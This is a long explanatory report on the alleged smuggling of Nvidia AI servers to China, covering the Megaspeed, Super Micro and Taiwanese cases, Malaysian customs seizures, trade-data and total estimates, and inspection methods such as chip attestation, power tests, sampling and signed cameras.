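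Megaspeed mostly bought Nvidia's chips through server makers, which built them into complete machines. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang told Congress diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That explanation fits a small reseller better than it fits Megaspeed, which Forlini describes as one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region and whose sites Nvidia visited.

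Chinese-owned buyers need a licence, so if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, its unlicensed purchases were unlawful even if every chip is still in Malaysia.

The evidence about who controls Megaspeed is contradictory. Tan Yong Pong was its chairman and chief executive in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate* (2026). Businesswoman Alice Huang led the company until 2025. Prosecutors now refer to an "Owner-1" who appears to match her description, but in the summer of 2026 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed.

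Some of Megaspeed's money came from China. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller, which profits when a company's shares fall, alleged that the technology group Alibaba had financed Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary. According to Dubitsky, the Financial Times later reported that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent money to Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as collateral. A lender with that claim could end up in control of the chips if the borrower failed to repay, so a seller should have asked about the loan, even though it does not make Alibaba the parent company.

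### What Nvidia's visits found

The New York Times article *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* had raised the possibility of diversion in October 2025. In mid-November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Bloomberg kept investigating, and *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the problems it found.

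Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found it was 50,000 too low. If the count covered the same purchases as the customs records, it left out more than a third of the chips. An inspector working from a list with the same omission could find every chip on it and not look for the other 50,000.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Chips in a warehouse have not been diverted yet, but, as with the boxed servers at the Super Micro audit, it is odd for a company that earns money by renting out chips to keep large numbers of them in storage.

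Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a lease in another company's name or servers that Megaspeed had since moved. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

Huang testified to the Senate that Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit, which Nvidia's earlier statements had left out. Teter responded by putting Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no-sell" list. Huang dated this to July 2025, though Nvidia and the US government say June.

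On this account, the visit worked, because inspectors treated a refusal as a red flag and stopped the sales. That is difficult to reconcile with what Nvidia told Bloomberg five months later. Nvidia could not have known that everything was where it should be if staff had still not seen inside the boxes, and if they had, it is unclear why Megaspeed stayed on the list. Nvidia also told Bloomberg in November that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and the government had said no. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed by then.

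In November 2025, after Nvidia's ban, Megaspeed brought about $787 million worth of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia, at least 17,544 of them, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has let it send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, but this many of its newest chips look more like an expansion than repairs. A server maker may have been filling an old order or may not have applied the ban. Either way, a no-sell list is of limited use unless the companies that build and sell the servers also follow it.

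### Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang

Jensen Huang has admitted an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He told senators that it lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, a period that includes the ban on sales to Megaspeed. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

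The affair matters to Nvidia's inspections because the company's staff had to be free to treat Megaspeed like any other customer. The evidence that they were is mixed. Teter blacklisted Megaspeed during the affair, so it did not stop Nvidia from acting, but he and Huang disagree about when Huang learned of the ban. On 1 December Huang told the leaders of two House committees that he had learned of it only "quite a bit later". The next day, Teter said under oath that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

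Huang also told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Independent directors at Nvidia are conducting their own investigation. Nvidia is separately reviewing some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, according to *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

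### The government's investigation of Megaspeed

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in May 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records a year later. In June 2025, US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed the visit in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

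The inspection led to no quick public action. The Commerce Department stopped its inquiry in late 2025, after Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the department paused because the Justice Department asked it to. Such a request would be normal if prosecutors were taking over, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. But the request does not explain why the investigators' superiors let Nvidia's lawyer contact the investigators.

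BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after the inspection, citing a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not have to prove that any chip had gone to China, and it did not state in its rule that one had. ChinaTechNews identifies one of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had sent chips to China, and in November 2026 it promised to cooperate with the US investigation. It says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

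### The superseding indictment of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment, the case in which the defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, as a defendant alongside Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang. All three face the three conspiracy counts from the March indictment. Oreskovic notes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged chip smuggling.

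The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the buyers were. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). U.S. Attorney Jamie McDonald said some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

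A compliance check worked at first, and the server maker placed a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the broker Willy Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not buy in its own name because it would fail the compliance checks. Liaw allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

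Second Order by TKN dates this request to around January 2025, before the formal hold. If that is right, Liaw was allegedly trying to get round the compliance staff before they had put their objection in writing. He is accused of hiding the buyer from Super Micro, whose board he had rejoined about a year earlier.

The alleged scheme continued after the hold. On about 1 April 2025, Liaw texted Shao to thank him "for bringing big business". A few weeks later, according to the charges, someone told a company in Southeast Asia to order 1,000 servers "that should be given to Mr. Sam". These were for a Chinese customer that prosecutors call Conglomerate-1 and say has ties to the military. In July, after Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly asked Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

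An order for 1,000 eight-chip servers is worth between $227 million and $400 million at the prices used earlier. A buyer can't easily hide an order that large from the seller, but can easily place it in another company's name. A hold on "Megaspeed" applies only to orders that carry that name or a known alias. To catch the others, compliance staff would have had to ask who was paying, and if prosecutors are right, the answer was Shao.

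Anyone inspecting Megaspeed would also have missed these orders. A server bought through a Japanese company and sent to China would never have been on a list of what Megaspeed's data centres should contain, so Nvidia could have matched every serial number at every Megaspeed site without learning that the server existed.

Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Megaspeed "was never a customer or end user". It also says that it has not been charged and has never been a target of the investigation, and that its outside investigation found no sales of controlled products to known restricted parties. Ehsan (2026), in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*, points out that this does not explain how servers could have left through another company. Super Micro's statement and the indictment can both be accurate, because the other companies allegedly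 served to keep Megaspeed's name off the orders.

Nvidia says it is cooperating with the authorities. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia, Jensen Huang or Alice Huang. Megaspeed is not on trial either, because all three defendants are individuals. Shao, like Chang, is a fugitive, and the Associated Press reported that he is believed to be in China. A jury may therefore never hear all the allegations about Shao, although prosecutors can use the same messages against Liaw.

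### Moving a chip and renting it out

Until November 2026, US law restricted sending a chip to a Chinese company but usually let the company use it over the internet, because BIS did not regard access to computing power as an export. For example, a Malaysian operator that owned 1,000 servers and had no Chinese parent needed a licence to send one of them to a customer in Shenzhen, but it could usually rent that customer remote access to all 1,000 without breaking the law.

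There was a narrow exception. BIS warned in May 2025 that a seller might need a licence if it knew the chips would train models for Chinese organisations for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training was lawful. So if Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned, it could have kept all 136,000 chips in Malaysia and rented them to companies in China without breaking the main controls, and an inspector might have found no violation because there was none.

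Supporters of allowing such rentals can argue that the United States keeps some influence over the hardware. It can press a Malaysian operator to disconnect a customer, or cut off the operator's supply of spare parts, but it cannot recover a server from Inner Mongolia. The host country and the American chip maker also earn money that might otherwise go to Chinese suppliers. Opponents can reply that a company could rent 10,000 chips for three months, download the model it trained, and run it in China without those chips. Disconnecting the company after the download would be too late.

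In their September 2026 study of verification methods, Avellar and Grunewald still described regulation of cloud access as a future possibility. BIS partly introduced it two months later, with a limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese-owned customers. The GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 would alone exceed that limit about 30 times over, even if each counted for only 21,000 TPP, which is an underestimate.

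BIS may still change the rule after reading the public comments. Congress has also considered adding the power to control remote access to the export-control statute, and the House passed a bill to do so, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. A statute would be harder for a later administration to undo than a BIS rule, as the quick withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule shows.

### What an inspector can learn about use

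A site visit is a poor way to find out who is using a server, because the machine looks the same whether its user is a university in Kuala Lumpur or a company in Hangzhou. An inspector can see that the servers are switched on, and can perhaps tell from their heat and power use that they are busy. Staff may mention a customer's name, and a section of the hall reserved for one client would justify a question. But in a hall with 8,000 chips, a Chinese customer could reach the November limit using about 7 per cent of them, and nobody walking around the hall would notice.

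The provider's records are more useful. Avellar and Grunewald use the term "compute provisioning audit" for a check of these records to see how much computing capacity the provider has supplied to each customer. They rate such audits as moderately effective but relatively invasive, and describe them as a new idea that no one yet uses to verify export controls.

Such an audit could start by comparing the computing time the provider can supply with the time it sells. A hall with 8,000 chips can supply 5.76 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the invoices add up to only 3 million, the provider may be using the rest itself, serving a customer it has left off the books, or leaving the chips idle. Some of the chips may also be gone.

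The electricity meter can help an auditor tell servers in use from servers that are idle or missing. At 10.2 kilowatts per server, the hall draws about 10 megawatts when all its servers are working hard. If the meter shows close to that all month, the servers are there and in use, and the auditor should ask who is using them. If it shows only 5 megawatts, half the servers may be idle or missing, and the auditor should inspect the racks.

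An auditor can also use usage logs to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. A customer that runs 2,000 chips together for six weeks without a break is probably training a large model. Traffic that rises and falls during the day suggests a finished model answering the public. The provider usually cannot see what the model is for, and should not be able to read its customers' data. An auditor could therefore infer that a customer was training a large model, but not whether it was a shopping assistant or a military system.

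The customer's identity is also uncertain, because an account records only the name given at sign-up. A company in Singapore with a local bank account may have a parent in Beijing, or may be renting capacity to resell it. Connections from Chinese network addresses would be a strong clue, but their absence would prove little, because staff can log in from an office abroad. The auditor has to investigate who owns the customer and who pays its bills, as a seller should before shipping servers. Honest customers may reasonably object to an American agency or its contractors seeing how much computing they buy, which is one reason to limit these audits to accounts near the legal threshold.

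A provider can also keep a separate set of accounts or leave part of its hardware out of the audit. The auditor should therefore get the purchase list from the server makers before asking the provider for anything. If Bloomberg's figure is right, an audit of Megaspeed that began with Nvidia's count would have left out the work done on 50,000 chips.

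## How servers are moved on to China and what trade records show

A diverted server has to cross at least one more border to reach China. At each border, someone declares what the goods are, what they are worth and where they are going, and a customs officer may open the box. Smugglers therefore have to deceive carriers and customs services as well as the seller. Customs services also compile the declarations into trade statistics, which researchers have used to look for signs of smuggling.

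### Boxes, descriptions and transit countries

Public records give only an outline of how the servers are moved on to China. In the Super Micro case, the real servers allegedly left in unmarked boxes. In New Jersey, BIS agents watched two men covering Nvidia labels. Unless they open a plain box, a freight handler or customs officer has no reason to think of export controls and no serial number to compare with the seller's records.

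Shippers falsely describe servers on customs declarations to avoid scrutiny. Officers at a large airport can open only a small share of the cargo, and they choose partly by the declared description. An officer who reads "AI servers" may ask for a permit, but one who reads "adapters" probably won't. The weight and value can still raise suspicion, since an eight-chip server often weighs more than 100 kilograms and costs several hundred thousand dollars. The shipper has to declare either an unusually high value for electrical parts or a false value as well.

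Sending the goods through another country hides the final destination from the first country's export officers, who see a sale to Indonesia or Japan. Officers in the second country see cargo only passing through. Hao Global's first boards took such a route, and Company-1's servers allegedly did too.

| Step | Where it appears in the public record | Document or officer it is aimed at |
|---|---|---|
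| Unmarked boxes or covered labels | Super Micro indictment and a BIS affidavit (alleged) | Freight handlers and customs officers who might recognise the maker's name |
| False description of the goods | Malaysian seizures (reported by customs), Taiwanese case (alleged) | The customs declaration, and officers who choose which boxes to open |
| False end user | Hao Global (admitted in a plea), Taiwanese case (alleged) | The seller's compliance staff and any licensing officer |
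| Transit through a third country | Taiwanese case (alleged), Malaysian seizures (reported by customs) | Export officers in the first country, who would question a shipment to China |

### Taiwan's indictment of nine people

All four steps except the unmarked boxes appear in a case that prosecutors brought in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, on 24 August 2026. They indicted nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, reached China.

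The declared user was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that its two managers wanted to resell servers and had got the company onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers. Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers through Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor, and signed an agreement not to pass them on to customers in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The servers were supposedly going into a hall run by the data-centre company Chief Telecom.

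An order of that size required Nvidia and Super Micro staff to inspect the site. At the 14 kilowatts per server used earlier, 130 servers would draw about 1.8 megawatts, and the defendants allegedly knew that Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth. TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that a senior Nvidia manager surnamed Chang (not the Super Micro manager Steven Chang) and a Super Micro employee allegedly gave a tour of a data centre to co-workers who knew nothing of the scheme. The two allegedly hid the fact that Flying Tiger did not have enough rented space there for its servers. Chang then allegedly reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

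The visitors came before delivery, when there were no servers to count, so this version of a ghost data centre needed no replicas. They could have discovered the problem by checking the lease and the power contract. But the advice to confirm a lease with the landlord might have failed, because one of the defendants was a project manager at Chief Telecom. A seller would have had to ask someone else at the company, or the electricity supplier.

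Flying Tiger allegedly obtained two servers, then 64, then another 64. Fifty of the first 66 went to China through Indonesia, and the other 16 went there directly. Eight from the last batch went to Japan, where some of the defendants had set up a company, and then through Hong Kong. Lee and Blanchard report in *Nine indicted over AI server exports* that the other 56 were also bound for a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the servers.

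The paperwork had stated that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Earlier in the case, Taiwan News reported that suspects had also played down the technology on customs declarations. One of the people indicted ran a customs clearance company. If such a firm joins a scheme, customs officers receive the false declaration from a business they are used to dealing with.

Prosecutors put the illicit proceeds at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 for each server that reached China. B300 servers sell there for around $1 million each, close to double the American price, according to TNW. The $21.2 million therefore looks more like profit than total revenue.

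The charges are mainly forgery and breach of trust. *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026) explains that exporting such servers from Taiwan to China was not directly illegal in Taiwan, although US law still applied. Taiwan News had described the exports as prohibited, but the charges fit 何's account better. As in Singapore's fraud case, prosecutors used ordinary criminal law against people who had allegedly deceived a seller. The ninth defendant is accused only in a related case, of issuing false invoices to move money out of Albatron.

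Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four defendants, including Chang, whom they call the "key figure". The Flying Tiger manager who allegedly received the proceeds was still wanted when prosecutors announced the indictment. The charges are unproven, and nobody has accused Nvidia as a company of wrongdoing in this case. In November, Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about foreign reports that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help, according to 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員*.

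三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* reports that the coast guard came across the scheme while investigating a drugs case. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. Both accounts may be true. Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list.

### Malaysia's permit rule and seizures

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there. Washington wanted to be sure that servers went to the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune (2025) reported. Later that year Malaysia began to require permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. (Transshipment means moving cargo from one ship or aircraft to another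 on the way to its destination.)

The rule would be much weaker if it covered only exports. Cargo can wait in an airport's free zone for its next flight without formally entering the country, so a smuggler could then argue that the servers had never formally entered Malaysia.

Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 AI servers in its free zone on 15 October 2026. The shipping papers listed them as electric components, and the shipper had no permit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs announced the seizure on 28 October. Officials suspect that a syndicate was behind five attempted smuggling operations, including one in June, when customs seized 72 servers at the same airport. The June shipment was worth 52.9 million ringgit, and its papers listed the servers as "computer components", according to The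 Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

These values suggest that the shipments held different machines. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, consistent with an eight-chip AI server. The June servers were worth about $180,000 each, so they may have been older or had fewer chips. Customs said only that the October shipment came from one Asian country and was going to another. China is a likely destination, given the price of such servers there, but no official has confirmed it.

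### What local customs can do that US inspectors cannot

Malaysian customs officers can open a crate at the airport without the owner's consent, seize its contents and summon the local company that handled it. BIS can intercept goods at American ports but not in Kuala Lumpur.

Customs officers can also inspect the goods in transit. Dummy servers and a well-prepared data hall do not help the shipper then, because the real servers are in the crate. The shipper cannot know which boxes customs will open.

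These powers depend on local law. Malaysia could seize the servers for lack of a permit because it had introduced a permit requirement the year before. TNW notes that the European Union's list of controlled goods does not include advanced AI chips, so customs officers in a member state without its own rule might have to let the same shipment through if it was accurately described.

Customs officers also have to choose the right crate to inspect, and smugglers can change route when one airport becomes stricter. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. Shipments that small are easy to miss, and a smuggler loses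 little when customs stops one.

### Comparing Malaysian and Chinese trade records

When a Malaysian company sells a server to a Chinese company, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Researchers call these paired records mirror data. The two countries' totals never match exactly, but a large difference needs an explanation.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written by Juniewicz for the research institute Epoch AI, compares the two countries' trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

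Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese trade statistics because the export controls are American, and selling controlled chips is not illegal within China (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). A Chinese importer can therefore often describe a server accurately, and may get into trouble with Chinese customs for not doing so. The shipper in Malaysia, however, has a reason to disguise it. If the shipper declares "electric components" in Kuala Lumpur and the importer declares a "server" in Shenzhen, the machine is counted in China's server imports but not in Malaysia's server exports. Cargo that only passes through a free zone may also be missing from Malaysia's export figures.

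There are several innocent reasons why two countries' records might differ:

- **Freight and insurance.** Import values usually include these costs and export values do not. If they added 10 per cent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion, so they explain almost none of the gap.
- **Timing.** A server that leaves in December may arrive in January. Over two years this makes little difference, especially for goods that travel by air.
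- **Customs codes.** Nvidia classifies AI servers under one code (8471.50) and separate accelerators under another (8473.30). An honest exporter might use the code for parts while the importer uses the one for complete machines. A researcher can test this by adding the two codes together on both sides.
- **Country of origin.** China normally attributes imports to the country that made them. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells them in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia.

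The last of these is the most serious, because Malaysia has a large electronics industry and much of its trade goes through Singapore and Hong Kong. A researcher would need to check whether Malaysia's server exports to those two places were large enough to fill the gap. The rule on origin also complicates the argument that servers were smuggled, because a server built in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia should count as Taiwanese in Chinese statistics unless someone changed the papers. The Keelung prosecutors allege that the defendants forged export documents to disguise where servers came from.

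Juniewicz describes the figures as "consistent with" smuggling, which is fair but falls short of proof. The gap is too large to be mainly due to freight costs or timing, but differences in codes or origin could still explain it. It is also uncertain what goods were shipped. In a report on Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, Tom's Hardware warned that customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

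If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 113,000 chips if importers declared $227,000 per eight-chip server, about 64,000 if they declared $400,000, and about 26,000 if they declared the Chinese resale price of around $1 million. The comparison leaves out servers that went through Indonesia or Thailand, so it cannot give a total for all routes. The two Malaysian seizures in 2026, worth about $25 million together, equal less than 1 per cent of the gap.

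### Estimates of the total

The broadest recent estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit weights chips by speed, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as more than two. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power.

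Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach the figure. The first starts with the about 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say have been diverted or have gone missing. Epoch AI reduces this total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that a quarter of diversion has been detected, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent.

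The estimate depends most on the assumed share of smuggled chips that investigators have found. If 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the reductions and they are a quarter of the total, smugglers moved 600,000. The total is under 190,000 if investigators have found 80 per cent, and 1.5 million if they have found 10 per cent. Epoch AI's central figure for this share is an informed guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

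The second method estimates sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplies an estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The method relies on newspaper investigations. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. The Financial Times later reported that more than $1 billion worth had been sold between April and July 2025, when the United States was restricting the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip it had previously allowed.

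In September 2026, C4ADS reported that, according to Chinese government records, universities and research institutes in China had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often small items in contracts worth millions, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Eight days later, Ferreira (2026) reported on far larger sales to China in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

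| Source | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Sellers in China and their volumes |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS estimate extended through 2025 |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged diversion and sales in China |
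| Juniewicz | 2024 to 2025 | $3.2 billion | not applicable | Gap in server trade between Malaysia and China |
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million | not applicable | 50 identified shipments through three countries |

### Why the estimates differ

C4ADS's figure is much smaller than the others because it counts only chips that the records name, which excludes any server described as "computer components". C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, so they do not contradict the larger estimates.

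The estimates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, are closer than the table suggests. Epoch AI's central estimate through 2025 is 466,000 chips, 23 per cent more than ChinaTalk's 378,000. The gap grows to 47 per cent in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer chips. The Super Micro indictment, which mentions B200s, and the Financial Times, which found them widely available in China, support that assumption.

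The three estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI modelled its calculation of Chinese sales on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

Analysts also have to decide which allegations to count. Epoch AI includes only 1,776 chips from the Hao Global case, the number it believes reached China based on the plea agreement. For Super Micro, it assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China. The prosecutors' specific figure is $510 million, but the indictment also alleges that "most" of Company-1's servers went there.

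Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of Epoch AI's starting total of 282,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's share, about 111,000, represents the 50,000 chips that were missing from Nvidia's count and that Nvidia says it later found. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China. Without them, the starting total would fall to about 171,000.

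## Inspection methods that a replica would fail

Nvidia says it found Megaspeed's missing chips in warehouses, but how reliable that claim is depends on how its staff identified them. Checking the serial number on a server's label is not enough, because labels can be moved. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that two brokers did this with a hair dryer. A photograph of a server is also inadequate, because it shows the case and not the chips. To tell a server from a replica, an inspector has to test something hard to imitate, such as the machine's speed or a secret key inside each chip.

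### Opening a server and switching it on

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to physically check that the equipment works and examine labels for signs of tampering. An inspector could choose servers at random, have staff remove the covers, and compare the insides with the manufacturer's pictures. An eight-chip server should contain eight GPU modules under large heat sinks. Staff would then connect the machine, and the inspector would run a demanding calculation for a few minutes. A server like Nvidia's DGX H100 should then draw close to its rated 10.2 kilowatts.

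The inspector needs only a laptop, a test program and a power meter, so the main constraint is time. At an illustrative 15 minutes each, 30 servers take seven and a half hours. An honest operator that charges $3 per chip-hour would also lose $1,440 in income if 30 eight-chip servers were out of use for two hours. The customers whose work stops may mind more than the operator, and Avellar and Grunewald class site visits as invasive.

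This test is hard to do in a warehouse, where the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case were found, because warehouses seldom have the power supply or cooling to run AI servers. An inspector who finds boxed servers could pick a few and ask the operator to take them to the data centre that will supposedly run them, while the inspector watches. An operator who has a real data centre should be able to do this within a day or two.

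Starting a machine does not prove that it is the right one, and the operator's software controls what its screen displays. The inspector should therefore run a test program from their own drive and time it, since a cheaper computer would be too slow. A fast result shows only that the machine is a fast AI server, which might not be the one listed on the export papers.

### Attestation by the chip

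Attestation closes that gap by having each chip prove its identity with a unique secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it. Avellar and Grunewald note that advanced AI chips already have this feature. They suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming with attestation from a switched-on chip.

In a typical test, the inspector's laptop sends the chip a long random number. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends back the digital signature. The laptop checks the signature against the manufacturer's records without receiving the key. A replica has no key, so it cannot produce a valid signature. A recording of an earlier reply also fails, because the number is new each time.

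The method is also fast. A laptop connected to a hall's internal network could query all 4,000 chips in an afternoon, while opening the hall's 500 servers would take 125 hours at 15 minutes each. The query would identify the chips without reading any customer's data. Most of the work would be writing the software and getting the manufacturer to supply a list that matches keys to serial numbers.

The main weakness of attestation is that a valid reply proves a genuine chip answered, but not that the chip is in the room. To guard against this, the inspector should disconnect the sampled server from outside networks and plug a laptop directly into it. Timing the replies could also help, and can be done remotely. Chips that are still in boxes cannot reply, so attestation, like switching servers on, cannot check boxed chips in a warehouse.

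### How many servers to test

The more servers an inspector tests in a day, the less thorough each test can be. If a fraction *f* of the servers at a site are fake and the inspector recognises a fake with probability *q*, each test of a randomly chosen server finds a fake with probability *fq*. The chance of finding at least one fake in *n* tests is then about 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ.

If one server in ten is fake, the results are:

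| Chance of recognising a fake | 30 servers tested | 100 servers tested | 300 servers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (*q* = 1) | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% (*q* = 0.5) | 79% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% (*q* = 0.1) | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0% (*q* = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An inspector who reads only labels cannot detect a replica with a convincing label. Reading all 2,107 labels at the August 2025 audit would therefore have been no better than reading 30. If every unit there was a replica, as the charges suggest, one proper test of any unit would have been enough to reveal a fake.

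The third row is probably too optimistic. The formula treats the tests as independent, but an inspector who does not know what a replica looks like will miss every one. Suppose instead that one inspector in ten always recognises a fake and the other nine never do. The average chance of recognising a fake is still 10 per cent, but the chance of detection with a sample of 30 servers falls from 26 per cent to just under 10 per cent, and a bigger sample hardly raises it. BIS would gain more by training its officers and giving them a test program than by having them inspect more servers.

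Sample size matters when only a few servers are fake. If one server in a hundred is fake and the test is perfect, an inspector who tests 30 servers has a 26 per cent chance of finding a fake, and would have to test about 300 to reach 95 per cent. In a hall of 2,000 servers, that one per cent would stand in for 20 real machines, worth between $4.5 million and $8 million at the prices used earlier. Attestation is useful here because it lets the inspector test every running server instead of a sample.

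The inspector must also choose the sample. An operator who picks which 30 servers to show can pick only genuine ones, even if many of the others in the building are fake.

### Fixed cameras with signed footage

The tests above show what is in the hall on one day. Cameras can show whether anything leaves afterwards, which matters because The Information reported that smugglers dismantled data centres after inspection.

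In the system Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator installs cameras that each hold their own secret key, much as the chips do. The key lets the auditor verify which camera produced the footage, and the camera marks the footage with the time and its location. The auditor controls the encrypted connection. Each camera is in view of at least one other, so another camera records anyone who covers or moves it. The operator could add a laser scanner, as some nuclear sites have, to detect movement across a boundary around the racks. Anyone trying to avoid detection would then have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

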